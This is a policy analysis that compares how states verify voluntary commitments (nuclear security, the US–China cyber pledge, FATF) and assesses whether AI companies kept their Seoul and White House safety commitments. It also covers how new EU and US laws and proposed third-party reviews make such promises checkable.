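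At the Hague summit, 35 countries promised to host periodic peer reviews of their nuclear security. But the host country invites the reviewers and can keep their findings confidential. Russia didn't join this initiative and stayed away from the final summit, two years after it annexed Crimea.

### A promise made under threat

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. The promise was not binding, and nobody had a right to check whether it was kept. Within a year, Chinese hacking of American companies seemed to have collapsed.

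Most of the evidence comes from one American security company. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups that the company believed worked in China or for Chinese interests, from early 2013 to mid-2016. Of these, 182 were at American organisations. The number of break-ins active in a given month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

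FireEye stresses that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Break-ins fell from about 70 a month to about 5, and about 30 of that drop of 65, or 46 per cent, had happened by July 2015. The promise can't have caused that part of the fall.

But most of the rest also disappeared quickly. Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten a month from autumn 2015. FireEye suggests that China may have arranged the drop just before Xi's visit to avoid bad publicity. If that were the whole explanation, the hackers should have returned after the visit, but they hadn't returned in force by the following May.

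The United States had been increasing the consequences of getting caught throughout this period. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such case against a foreign government's staff. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and later that year newspapers reported that his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. Xi was also reorganising the army and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain, which may have stopped some hackers who were working on the side. FireEye credits the combination of these pressures. The promise came within a few weeks of the threat of sanctions, so monthly counts can't separate their effects.

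The count has limits. FireEye sees mainly its own customers' networks, and a drop in detected break-ins could partly reflect hackers getting better at hiding. A bigger problem is establishing why files were stolen, because the promise banned theft for commercial gain but not ordinary spying. For example, FireEye found groups collecting files on navigation software that could have helped an army or a manufacturer. Nobody could say whether this broke the promise without knowing who used the files.

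American officials later concluded that China was breaking the 2015 agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal commercial secrets, and its deputy head said this violated the agreement. China denied the accusation. The hackers had allegedly broken into companies that run other firms' computer networks, starting by 2014 and continuing after the agreement. Firms can easily miss a theft carried out through their network provider, so the earlier collapse in detected break-ins is slightly weaker evidence that the agreement worked.

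The two governments held high-level talks on cybercrime three times by the end of 2016 and once more in 2017, under a new name. By the time of the charges, they were in a trade war. The American tariffs were partly a response to Chinese technology theft, but they also had many other causes, so restraint by hackers alone would not have ended them. This made the threat that had supported the promise much less useful.

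### A list that banks read

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards that are not based on a treaty, yet it checks governments' compliance far more thoroughly than most treaties require. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It issues 40 recommendations on topics such as how banks identify their customers. About 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them.

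FATF and its regional partner bodies examine each country in turn:

1. The country sends in its laws, statistics and case records.
2. Experts from other governments visit for about two weeks and question officials, police and banks.
3. The experts grade the country's laws against each recommendation. They also grade results in 11 areas, for example whether prosecutors convict money launderers.
4. All the members debate the draft, and FATF publishes the final report.
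5. A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, it goes on the public "grey list" with an agreed plan of reforms, and another team visits before it comes off.

The grey list imposes no formal restrictions. A separate blacklist names countries that don't cooperate, and FATF asks its members to take measures against them. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a new round of examinations began in late 2025, will take nearly six years, and puts more weight on results than earlier rounds did.

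This is peer review, although the visits make it more thorough than a review of documents alone. The experts can ask a bank what it does and compare the answer with what the ministry wrote, but they can't arrive unannounced or search for hidden accounts.

The penalty comes mostly from private banks. Banks that deal with customers in a grey-listed country have to do extra checks and face more risk of trouble with regulators, so some cut back or leave. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui estimated that banking and capital inflows fall by only 1.3 to 2.6 per cent.

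For a country that produces $20 billion a quarter, the older estimate means a loss of about $1.5 billion in inflows and the newer one a loss of $260 million to $520 million. The newer estimate is smaller partly because Lagarda and Verastegui set out to measure only the effect of the listing itself. Investors often see a listing coming, so some of the damage happens earlier, during the evaluation.

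Some earlier researchers found no effect. The effect is also hard to isolate, because countries are listed for having weak controls, which might deter investors even without the list. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore looked for a sudden change in inflows when the list was published, since a country's underlying weaknesses would not have changed on that date. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

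Pakistan's case shows that FATF's grey list can push a government into politically difficult decisions. FATF added Pakistan to the list in 2018. India and the United States accuse Hafiz Saeed of planning the 2008 Mumbai attacks, but he had spent years largely free. In February 2020, days before an FATF meeting, a Pakistani court jailed him for financing terrorism. Pakistan left the list in October 2022 after completing 34 required actions.

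Pakistan's listing also shows how a forum can handle objectors. FATF decides by consensus, but in practice one or two objectors can't stop a listing. By most accounts, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey at first opposed listing Pakistan, and the decision went through once only Turkey still objected. In the forums that stalled over biological weapons and cyberspace, a single government could hold up everyone else.

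None of this shows that money laundering has fallen. Lagarda and Verastegui say they measured financial pressure, not crime. They also cite research arguing that listing can trap poorer countries in a cycle of superficial reform. A government may find it easier to pass a law and hold a few trials than to stop a powerful family from moving money.

The pressure is also uneven. Lagarda and Verastegui find that inflows fall mostly in emerging and developing economies and in economies more open to trade and foreign capital. Politics also protects some larger countries. Ukraine asked FATF to blacklist Russia after the 2022 invasion, but in 2023 the members suspended Russia's membership without blacklisting it.

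### What took the inspectors' place

| | Incidents at Sea | Nuclear Security Summits | US–China cyber promise | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who took part** | Two navies | 53 states over four summits | Two governments | G7 and other members; about 200 jurisdictions accept the standards |
| **What outsiders could observe** | Nearly every breach, at first hand | Material leaving a country, but not daily security at home | Some thefts, but rarely their purpose | Laws, court records and bank procedures, but not hidden money |
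| **Technical group** | None; naval officers did the work | None to check pledges | A group on norms; private firms detected the thefts | Expert assessors from other governments |
| **Review of implementation** | Yearly meeting of officers | States' own reports at the next summit | Ministerial talks, which lapsed | Repeated peer review with visits |
| **Outside event** | Collisions in the 1960s; the 1972 Moscow summit | Fear of nuclear terrorism after 2001 | US criminal charges and threatened sanctions | Worry about drug money; later, the attacks of September 2001 |
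| **What did most of the work** | Visible breaches and little gain from cheating | Pledges that suited the states making them, and outside help | Threatened sanctions | Market penalties |

Whether an agreement is legally binding explains very little of this. The only binding agreement of the four had no outside checks, and the FATF standards, which have the most, aren't binding.

FATF assessors get access partly because they ask for little that a rival could use in a war. Court records and bank procedures may embarrass a government, but they don't help an enemy choose targets. On Coe and Vaynman's theory, one would expect governments to accept a lot of monitoring in such cases. Disclosure was more dangerous at the nuclear summits, because a full account of how a country guards its uranium would help someone steal it.

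Private penalties have also been more durable than government threats. Obama's threat of sanctions worked only while Beijing believed that he would impose them and that restraint would prevent them. A bank that avoids a grey-listed country is protecting itself, so no president has to decide whether the punishment is worth a diplomatic dispute. But banks respond because FATF's members include the countries that run the world's main financial centres. A forum whose members didn't control something other countries badly need could copy FATF's peer reviews and lists, but would probably have much less effect.

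## Have AI developers kept the promises they made at summits?

AI companies have no equivalent of FATF's examinations, so researchers have had to judge from public documents whether the companies kept their summit promises. The best-known promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the commitments would "ensure" that leading developers were open and accountable about their safety plans, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024).

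### What the companies promised at Seoul

Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its models. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. By then, the American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed (MLex, 2025). That brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese, since Zhipu (now Z.ai) had signed at Seoul.

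According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme case, each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

| What a signatory promised | Can an outsider tell whether it did so? |
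|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Yes, apart from disputes over what counts as a framework |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Yes, by reading the framework, though the thresholds may be too vague to apply |
| Give public reasons for changes to its approach | Largely, by comparing versions |
| Explain how outsiders help to assess its risks, "if at all" | Yes, but a company could answer that they don't |
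| Test models for severe risks | Only as far as it publishes the results |
| Not develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds | Rarely, since the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results |

Suppose a company promises not to release a model that gives novices "substantial" help in making a biological weapon. In its tests, novices complete 25 per cent of the steps without the model and 40 per cent with it. The company decides that 15 percentage points isn't substantial and releases the model. A critic may disagree but can't show that the company broke its promise. If the company had published its results and a limit of ten percentage points, both would be able to see the breach.

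The promise not to develop a dangerous model is even harder to check, because a company can train a model and use it internally without telling anyone. Companies may also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or give away too many commercial secrets. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue it has nothing to report.

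### Who published a framework

METR, an American research group that tests AI models, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list had eleven entries, including a draft from xAI. By December 2025, Nvidia's framework had brought the total to twelve. METR named six signatories that still had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. It didn't count IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, whose framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. By this count, ten of the 16 original signatories and two of the four that joined later had produced a framework.

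The December count of 12 is the latest complete one and remains the best figure for late 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found that Mistral and Z.ai still hadn't published a safety framework by 3 June 2026. The total in June was therefore at least 12 and at most 18, depending on how many of the other six companies had published one since December. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has signed an EU code under which developers give one to regulators, but at Seoul it promised to publish.

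*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a frontier safety policy. Zhang and colleagues add that the problem isn't specific to China, and five of the eight signatories that hadn't published are from elsewhere. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to the Seoul commitments. But Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation.

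A company's leaders may take the danger seriously even if the company fails to publish. Among leaders of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, only Z.ai's chief executive signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

### Did the summit cause the frameworks?

Some companies already had frameworks when they promised to write one. Most of the dates below come from a March 2026 copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The date of the final version of xAI's framework comes from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

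| Company | First framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023, as a trial version |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before the Seoul summit |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | By March 2025 |
| xAI | Draft by March 2025; final version on 20 August 2025 |
| Nvidia | Between March and December 2025 |

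The Seoul commitments can't be the reason Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks. Google DeepMind may have timed the release of its framework for the summit, but it must have started work on it earlier. So at most nine of the twelve companies could have written a framework because of the commitments. One of those nine, Magic, probably started writing before it signed, because it signed only days before the deadline and had a framework by March.

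Meta and Microsoft both published in the final week before the Paris summit. The two summits were 265 days apart, so a company that picked a date at random between them would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of publishing that week. The Paris summit very probably determined when they published, but they might have published eventually without it, because European regulators were already drafting rules that would call for similar documents.

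Comparing signatories with companies that didn't sign would help show whether the commitments changed behavior, but nearly all the leading Western developers signed. Among five Chinese companies, signing made no visible difference. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the obvious non-signatories, haven't published a framework, and neither have Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed.

The summit probably led companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to put a policy in writing sooner than they otherwise would have, which is a modest achievement but the most plausible one to credit it with.

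### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can easily publish a framework that leaves it free to do what it likes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked which of the twelve frameworks included what the companies had promised at Seoul. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development.

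By late 2025, only six of the 20 signatories had put in writing both when they would stop developing a model and when they would refuse to release it. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count doesn't measure how strict their conditions were.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure the quality of the twelve frameworks. They scored each one on 65 criteria, such as whether a company says how much risk it will accept and who can overrule a decision to release a model. A framework scored 0 per cent on any criterion it didn't mention, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

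The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Most of those criteria aren't in the Seoul text, so the median doesn't mean that a typical company kept 18 per cent of its promises.

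A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. The researchers built an imaginary composite framework from the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80 and 0 on two equally important criteria and another scored 0 and 60, they would average 40 and 30, but the composite would average 70. The composite of all twelve companies' frameworks scored 54 per cent, three times the median. At least one developer has written down each part of it, so the others can't easily argue that such promises are impossible. A company might still find it much harder to adopt all of them at once.

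The gap was widest for the rules on who makes decisions and who checks them, where the composite scored 75 per cent and the median framework scored 20 per cent. For instance, G42 promised yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mentioned outside expertise but did not commit to any audit. No company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

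The scores depend heavily on the method. SaferAI and another rating project, AI Lab Watch, both give Google DeepMind 20 per cent, but SaferAI gives Meta 21 per cent and AI Lab Watch gives it 5. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

More importantly, the study scored companies' documents, not their conduct, so a company could score higher or lower than its conduct deserved. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. The company promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on them. Its draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's hacking skills exceeded. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

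There is some evidence that companies follow their frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security and safeguards when it launched Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the framework's thresholds. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a precaution. It probably took some effort and caused some inconvenience, so the framework seems to have affected Anthropic's conduct. But Anthropic had adopted the framework before the Seoul summit, and it decided for itself when the threshold might apply and which safeguards were enough.

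Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies weakened their promises in later versions without giving a clear reason. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were free to revise their approach but had agreed to say why, which is one of the few Seoul promises that outsiders can check. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, readers can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or just lowered its standards.

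### The promises to the White House

Researchers have studied more closely whether companies kept earlier promises they made to the US government rather than at an international summit. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights from theft.

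*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each of the 16 companies on whether there is evidence that it met them. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent across three indicators. Eleven scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over half of the available points.

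The 11 companies that scored zero may still protect their models from theft, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to publish its defenses, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the 11 also train few models of their own, so they have less to protect. The low score is still a problem for anyone relying on the promise, because outsiders can't tell which companies protect their models well.

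The 53 per cent could be too low, because companies could have done more than they disclosed, or too high, because the researchers didn't test what companies published about themselves. The researchers also stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, before the Seoul deadline and before most of the safety frameworks existed, so the score may not describe the companies today.

The study also does not show that the promises changed anything. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety, so their high scores may reflect a selection effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed. The White House had not set up a procedure to monitor the promises.

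### Reports to the G7

The G7 has at least given companies a standard form for reporting what they do. Its 2023 Hiroshima AI Process led to a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a website where developers can report how they follow it. Companies answer a long questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

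The Future of Life Institute found that three of the nine developers in its index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had filed substantive reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The three Chinese companies had not filed either, but China isn't a G7 member. Microsoft and Amazon, which the index doesn't cover, were among the companies that supported the reporting tool at its launch, according to MLex.

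As the Future of Life Institute describes it, the process ends when a company's answers are published. There are no visits or follow-up questions, and nobody has to judge whether the answers are true. This makes it self-reporting, one level below FATF's peer review. Anyone who doubts an answer has to look for a contradiction in the company's other publications.

The common questionnaire still has some value. Companies that answer the same questions are easier to compare than companies that each write their own framework, and a false answer in an official report would be more embarrassing than a vague one in a company blog post. In the earlier model, the form might slightly raise both *p* and *L*. It can't do this for companies that don't file, which appear to face no penalty beyond a lower score in indexes like this one.

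### Anthropic's revised pledge to pause

A company gives up far more by promising to stop developing a model than by promising to publish a document, especially when competitors are close behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development whenever its safety measures were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

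Anthropic's reason, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, was that pausing is a collective action problem. Suppose five developers each contribute two percentage points to a total 10 per cent chance of disaster. If one pauses, its customers and researchers move to the other four, whose work together then adds one more percentage point of risk. The total falls only to 9 per cent, and the company that paused may go out of business. If all five paused, this source of risk would disappear. A company could therefore sincerely want everyone to pause and still refuse to do so alone.

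The argument is reasonable, but it also shows how little anyone could rely on the original pledge. Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it signed the Seoul commitments, and the Seoul text makes no exception for it. A pledge to stop only when rivals are far behind is much easier to keep, because a company with a large lead can wait with less risk of being overtaken.

The policy director of METR, which had helped Anthropic develop the first version of the policy, called the change further evidence that society isn't ready for catastrophic risks from AI. He also warned that losing thresholds that a model either crosses or doesn't could lead to a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger grows gradually and never triggers an alarm.

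It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. Its defenders could point out that the pledge lets signatories' approaches "evolve" as long as they explain the changes, and Anthropic did give its reasons. Its critics could reply that this clause covers the methods a company uses to control risk, and doesn't permit a company to develop a model whose risks it can't control. Two hostile readers would probably never agree, so the pledge fails the test of precision on its most demanding requirement.

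Nobody has the authority to rule on whether developers have kept their promises. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that a company is accountable only if outsiders can see what it does, make it justify itself before a competent body and impose consequences. He finds all three conditions missing from developers' voluntary commitments. This is one analyst's rating, and it seems too harsh on whether outsiders can see what companies do, since METR and others could compare Anthropic's old and new policies and object in public. He is right that Anthropic didn't have to answer them.

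The change also seems to have done little damage to Anthropic's reputation. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse it, yet still gave the company a C+, the highest overall grade of the nine companies. One reason is that Anthropic's main rivals had retreated too. The institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. If every leading company lowers its standards, customers and critics who compare them have little reason to single one out.

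Frequent revisions make it even harder to check whether a company kept its promises, because the checker must first establish which version was in force at the time. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025, and five more starting in February 2026.

The enforcement school would have predicted much of this. Most companies kept the easy promise to publish a framework, but four of the leading ones weakened the harder promise to pause once competition made that promise a burden. The managerial school can explain some of the delays in publishing, since a framework takes time and expertise to write. It explains the weakened pause pledges less well, because the companies that weakened them are among the richest and most technically capable signatories.

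By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing or pausing frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute notes that they attached heavy conditions: several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on terms that others could verify. None of the three has said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

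## How have voluntary AI promises become duties that can be checked?

Since January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to seek a fine of up to $1 million from a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. When Anthropic published its framework in 2023, outsiders had no right to check whether the company followed it, and a breach would have damaged only its reputation. The Seoul commitments later turned publishing a framework into a public promise with a deadline. Anyone could see which companies had published one, but there was no penalty for failing to do so.

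Laws in Europe and the United States now attach penalties to versions of the same promise.

| Law | What a developer must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Assess and reduce severe risks; developers that follow the Code of Practice give the regulator a framework | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
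| **California's SB 53** | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | The Attorney General, who can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

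Illinois has gone further on checking. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028.

### A regulator that can test models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks. By default, this duty covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, an optional, detailed set of instructions published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act still binds it. The European Commission (2025) published the Code's safety chapter with a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

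The Commission can now enforce these rules against new models, and will be able to enforce them against older ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. It can first demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market.

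These powers amount to independent verification because the Commission has its own access rights. The fines can also be large, up to €600 million for a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

### Holding companies to their own words

California relies more on publication. SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires each developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the use of outside testers and the risks of using models inside the company. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

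*What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, contrasts California's system with the European one, in which companies send their plans privately to a regulator. California's disclosures contain less detail, but journalists and rival companies can read them.

California's law also gives legal force to the Seoul promise to explain changes. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the law sets no minimum level of safety for a framework. A company that wanted to drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, could publish a weaker framework with its reasons, and nobody could reject them.

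Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. A company that sets itself a numerical limit risks a fine if its own test results exceed it, while one that promises only not to give "substantial" help can dispute whether it broke its promise. Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. All twelve companies they studied scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

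Violations are also hard to detect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the earlier model, if the chance of detection is 0.5, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000, so it can't by itself deter a breach worth more than that to the company.

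The whistleblower protection may be more effective than the fine. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, the people most likely to know about a breach. They can report to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger to the public.

Legislators weakened both the penalties and the checks before they passed the bill. According to a floor analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also dropped the requirement that companies publish their assessments of risks from internal use. Companies send the state confidential summaries instead.

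A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The delay would have given an auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require audits. Rost adds that SB 53 covers reporting and gives the state no authority over whether a company may deploy a model.

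### Did the summits lead to these laws?

A summit could supply a law's wording, build support for it, or cause legislators to pass a law they otherwise wouldn't have. There is some evidence that the AI forums helped with wording and support, but very little that they caused any of these laws.

The European, Californian and New York rules resemble the Seoul commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares them and finds that they broadly agree on publishing safety plans and on assessing and reducing risks. But *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, points out that the Seoul text drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Legislators could therefore have taken the idea directly from the companies.

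California's legislators seem to have turned voluntary promises into legal duties with SB 53. In the bill's official findings, they credited "the major artificial intelligence developers" with making frameworks an industry best practice, and mentioned neither Seoul nor the G7. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, used almost the same words. All four companies had made safety promises to the White House as well as at Seoul, so neither statement shows that Seoul was the source.

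The link is more explicit in Europe. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the G7's Hiroshima code inspired the AI Act, and the Act requires the Code of Practice's drafters to take "international approaches" into account. But the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted for rules on general-purpose models in June 2023, four months before the G7 published its code. The G7 could have influenced the Act's details, but it didn't start the legislation.

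The Seoul commitments came too late to influence the EU AI Act. EU governments gave final approval to the Act on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies made the commitments. The commitments could still have influenced the Code of Practice, which experts began drafting later that year.

Seoul probably did more to build support in California. Companies such as Meta and Microsoft had already met its deadline for publishing frameworks when Wiener amended SB 53 in July 2025 to make them compulsory for the largest developers. Their frameworks made it easier to argue that publishing one was normal practice, and a company that already has one loses less when a law requires it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed it.

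The summits also supplied some of the evidence that legislators used. The Assembly committee's analysis bases its account of the risks on the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. It also quotes the report's warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. This is a small example of a forum affecting beliefs about danger, though the committee cited many other sources.

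The best evidence that California would have acted anyway is an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047. Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe.

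Newsom then appointed a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), recommended greater transparency and a system for reporting incidents. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed but largely avoided legal liability. When Wiener presented SB 53, he traced it to the veto and the expert group, according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, so it would probably have passed something like SB 53 without any summit.

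New York's RAISE Act draws more directly on California's SB 53 than on the Seoul commitments. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten to follow it closely.

### Third-party compliance reviews

A company's report on itself is more useful if someone else has checked it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside firm could examine whether a company follows its own safety framework. Such a review would not assess whether the framework is adequate, so a company could pass by following a weak one. Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

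A reviewer could start with published policies and organisation charts, which show how the company intends to govern itself. Internal reports would show what procedures it has set up, and staff interviews would help establish whether people follow them. In the most thorough reviews, the reviewer would also look at the company's code and monitoring systems.

The reviewer then has to turn promises into things to check. Suppose a company's framework includes a promise to run a biological-weapons test before every release. The reviewer could list the year's 12 releases and look up the date of each test. If one test took place two days after the release, the company broke its promise, whatever the test found. The reviewer couldn't check a promise to test "as appropriate" this way.

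Homewood and colleagues suggest three possible designs.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and a firm that tests AI models | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| **Evidence** | Policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
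| **What the public learns** | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| **If the company fails** | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| **Timing** | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist design would be of little use to outsiders, because a company could fail the review, release its next model on schedule and still truthfully announce that a review had taken place. A regulator or rival would need to know at least the overall result.

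A more thorough review means higher reviewer's fees for the company and more time spent by its managers, engineers and lawyers on interviews and documents. Some of these costs are the same whatever the size of the company, so they are hardest for small developers to bear.

Reviews can also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping documents in a secure room, recording which files a reviewer opens and giving each reviewer access to only part of the material.

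This conflict between transparency and security is milder than the one that makes arms inspections difficult, because a company can choose its reviewer and sue a firm that leaks its secrets, while a government can do little about a foreign inspector who has returned home. But a reviewer that the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticise it. METR, one of the possible reviewers the paper names, has a researcher among the paper's contributors, so the proposal isn't entirely disinterested.

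Reviews could ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it weakened its pledge to pause. Some companies base how much risk they accept partly on what competitors have released. If an independent reviewer confirmed that a competitor was taking its promised precautions, a company would have less reason to drop its own.

### The White House accord

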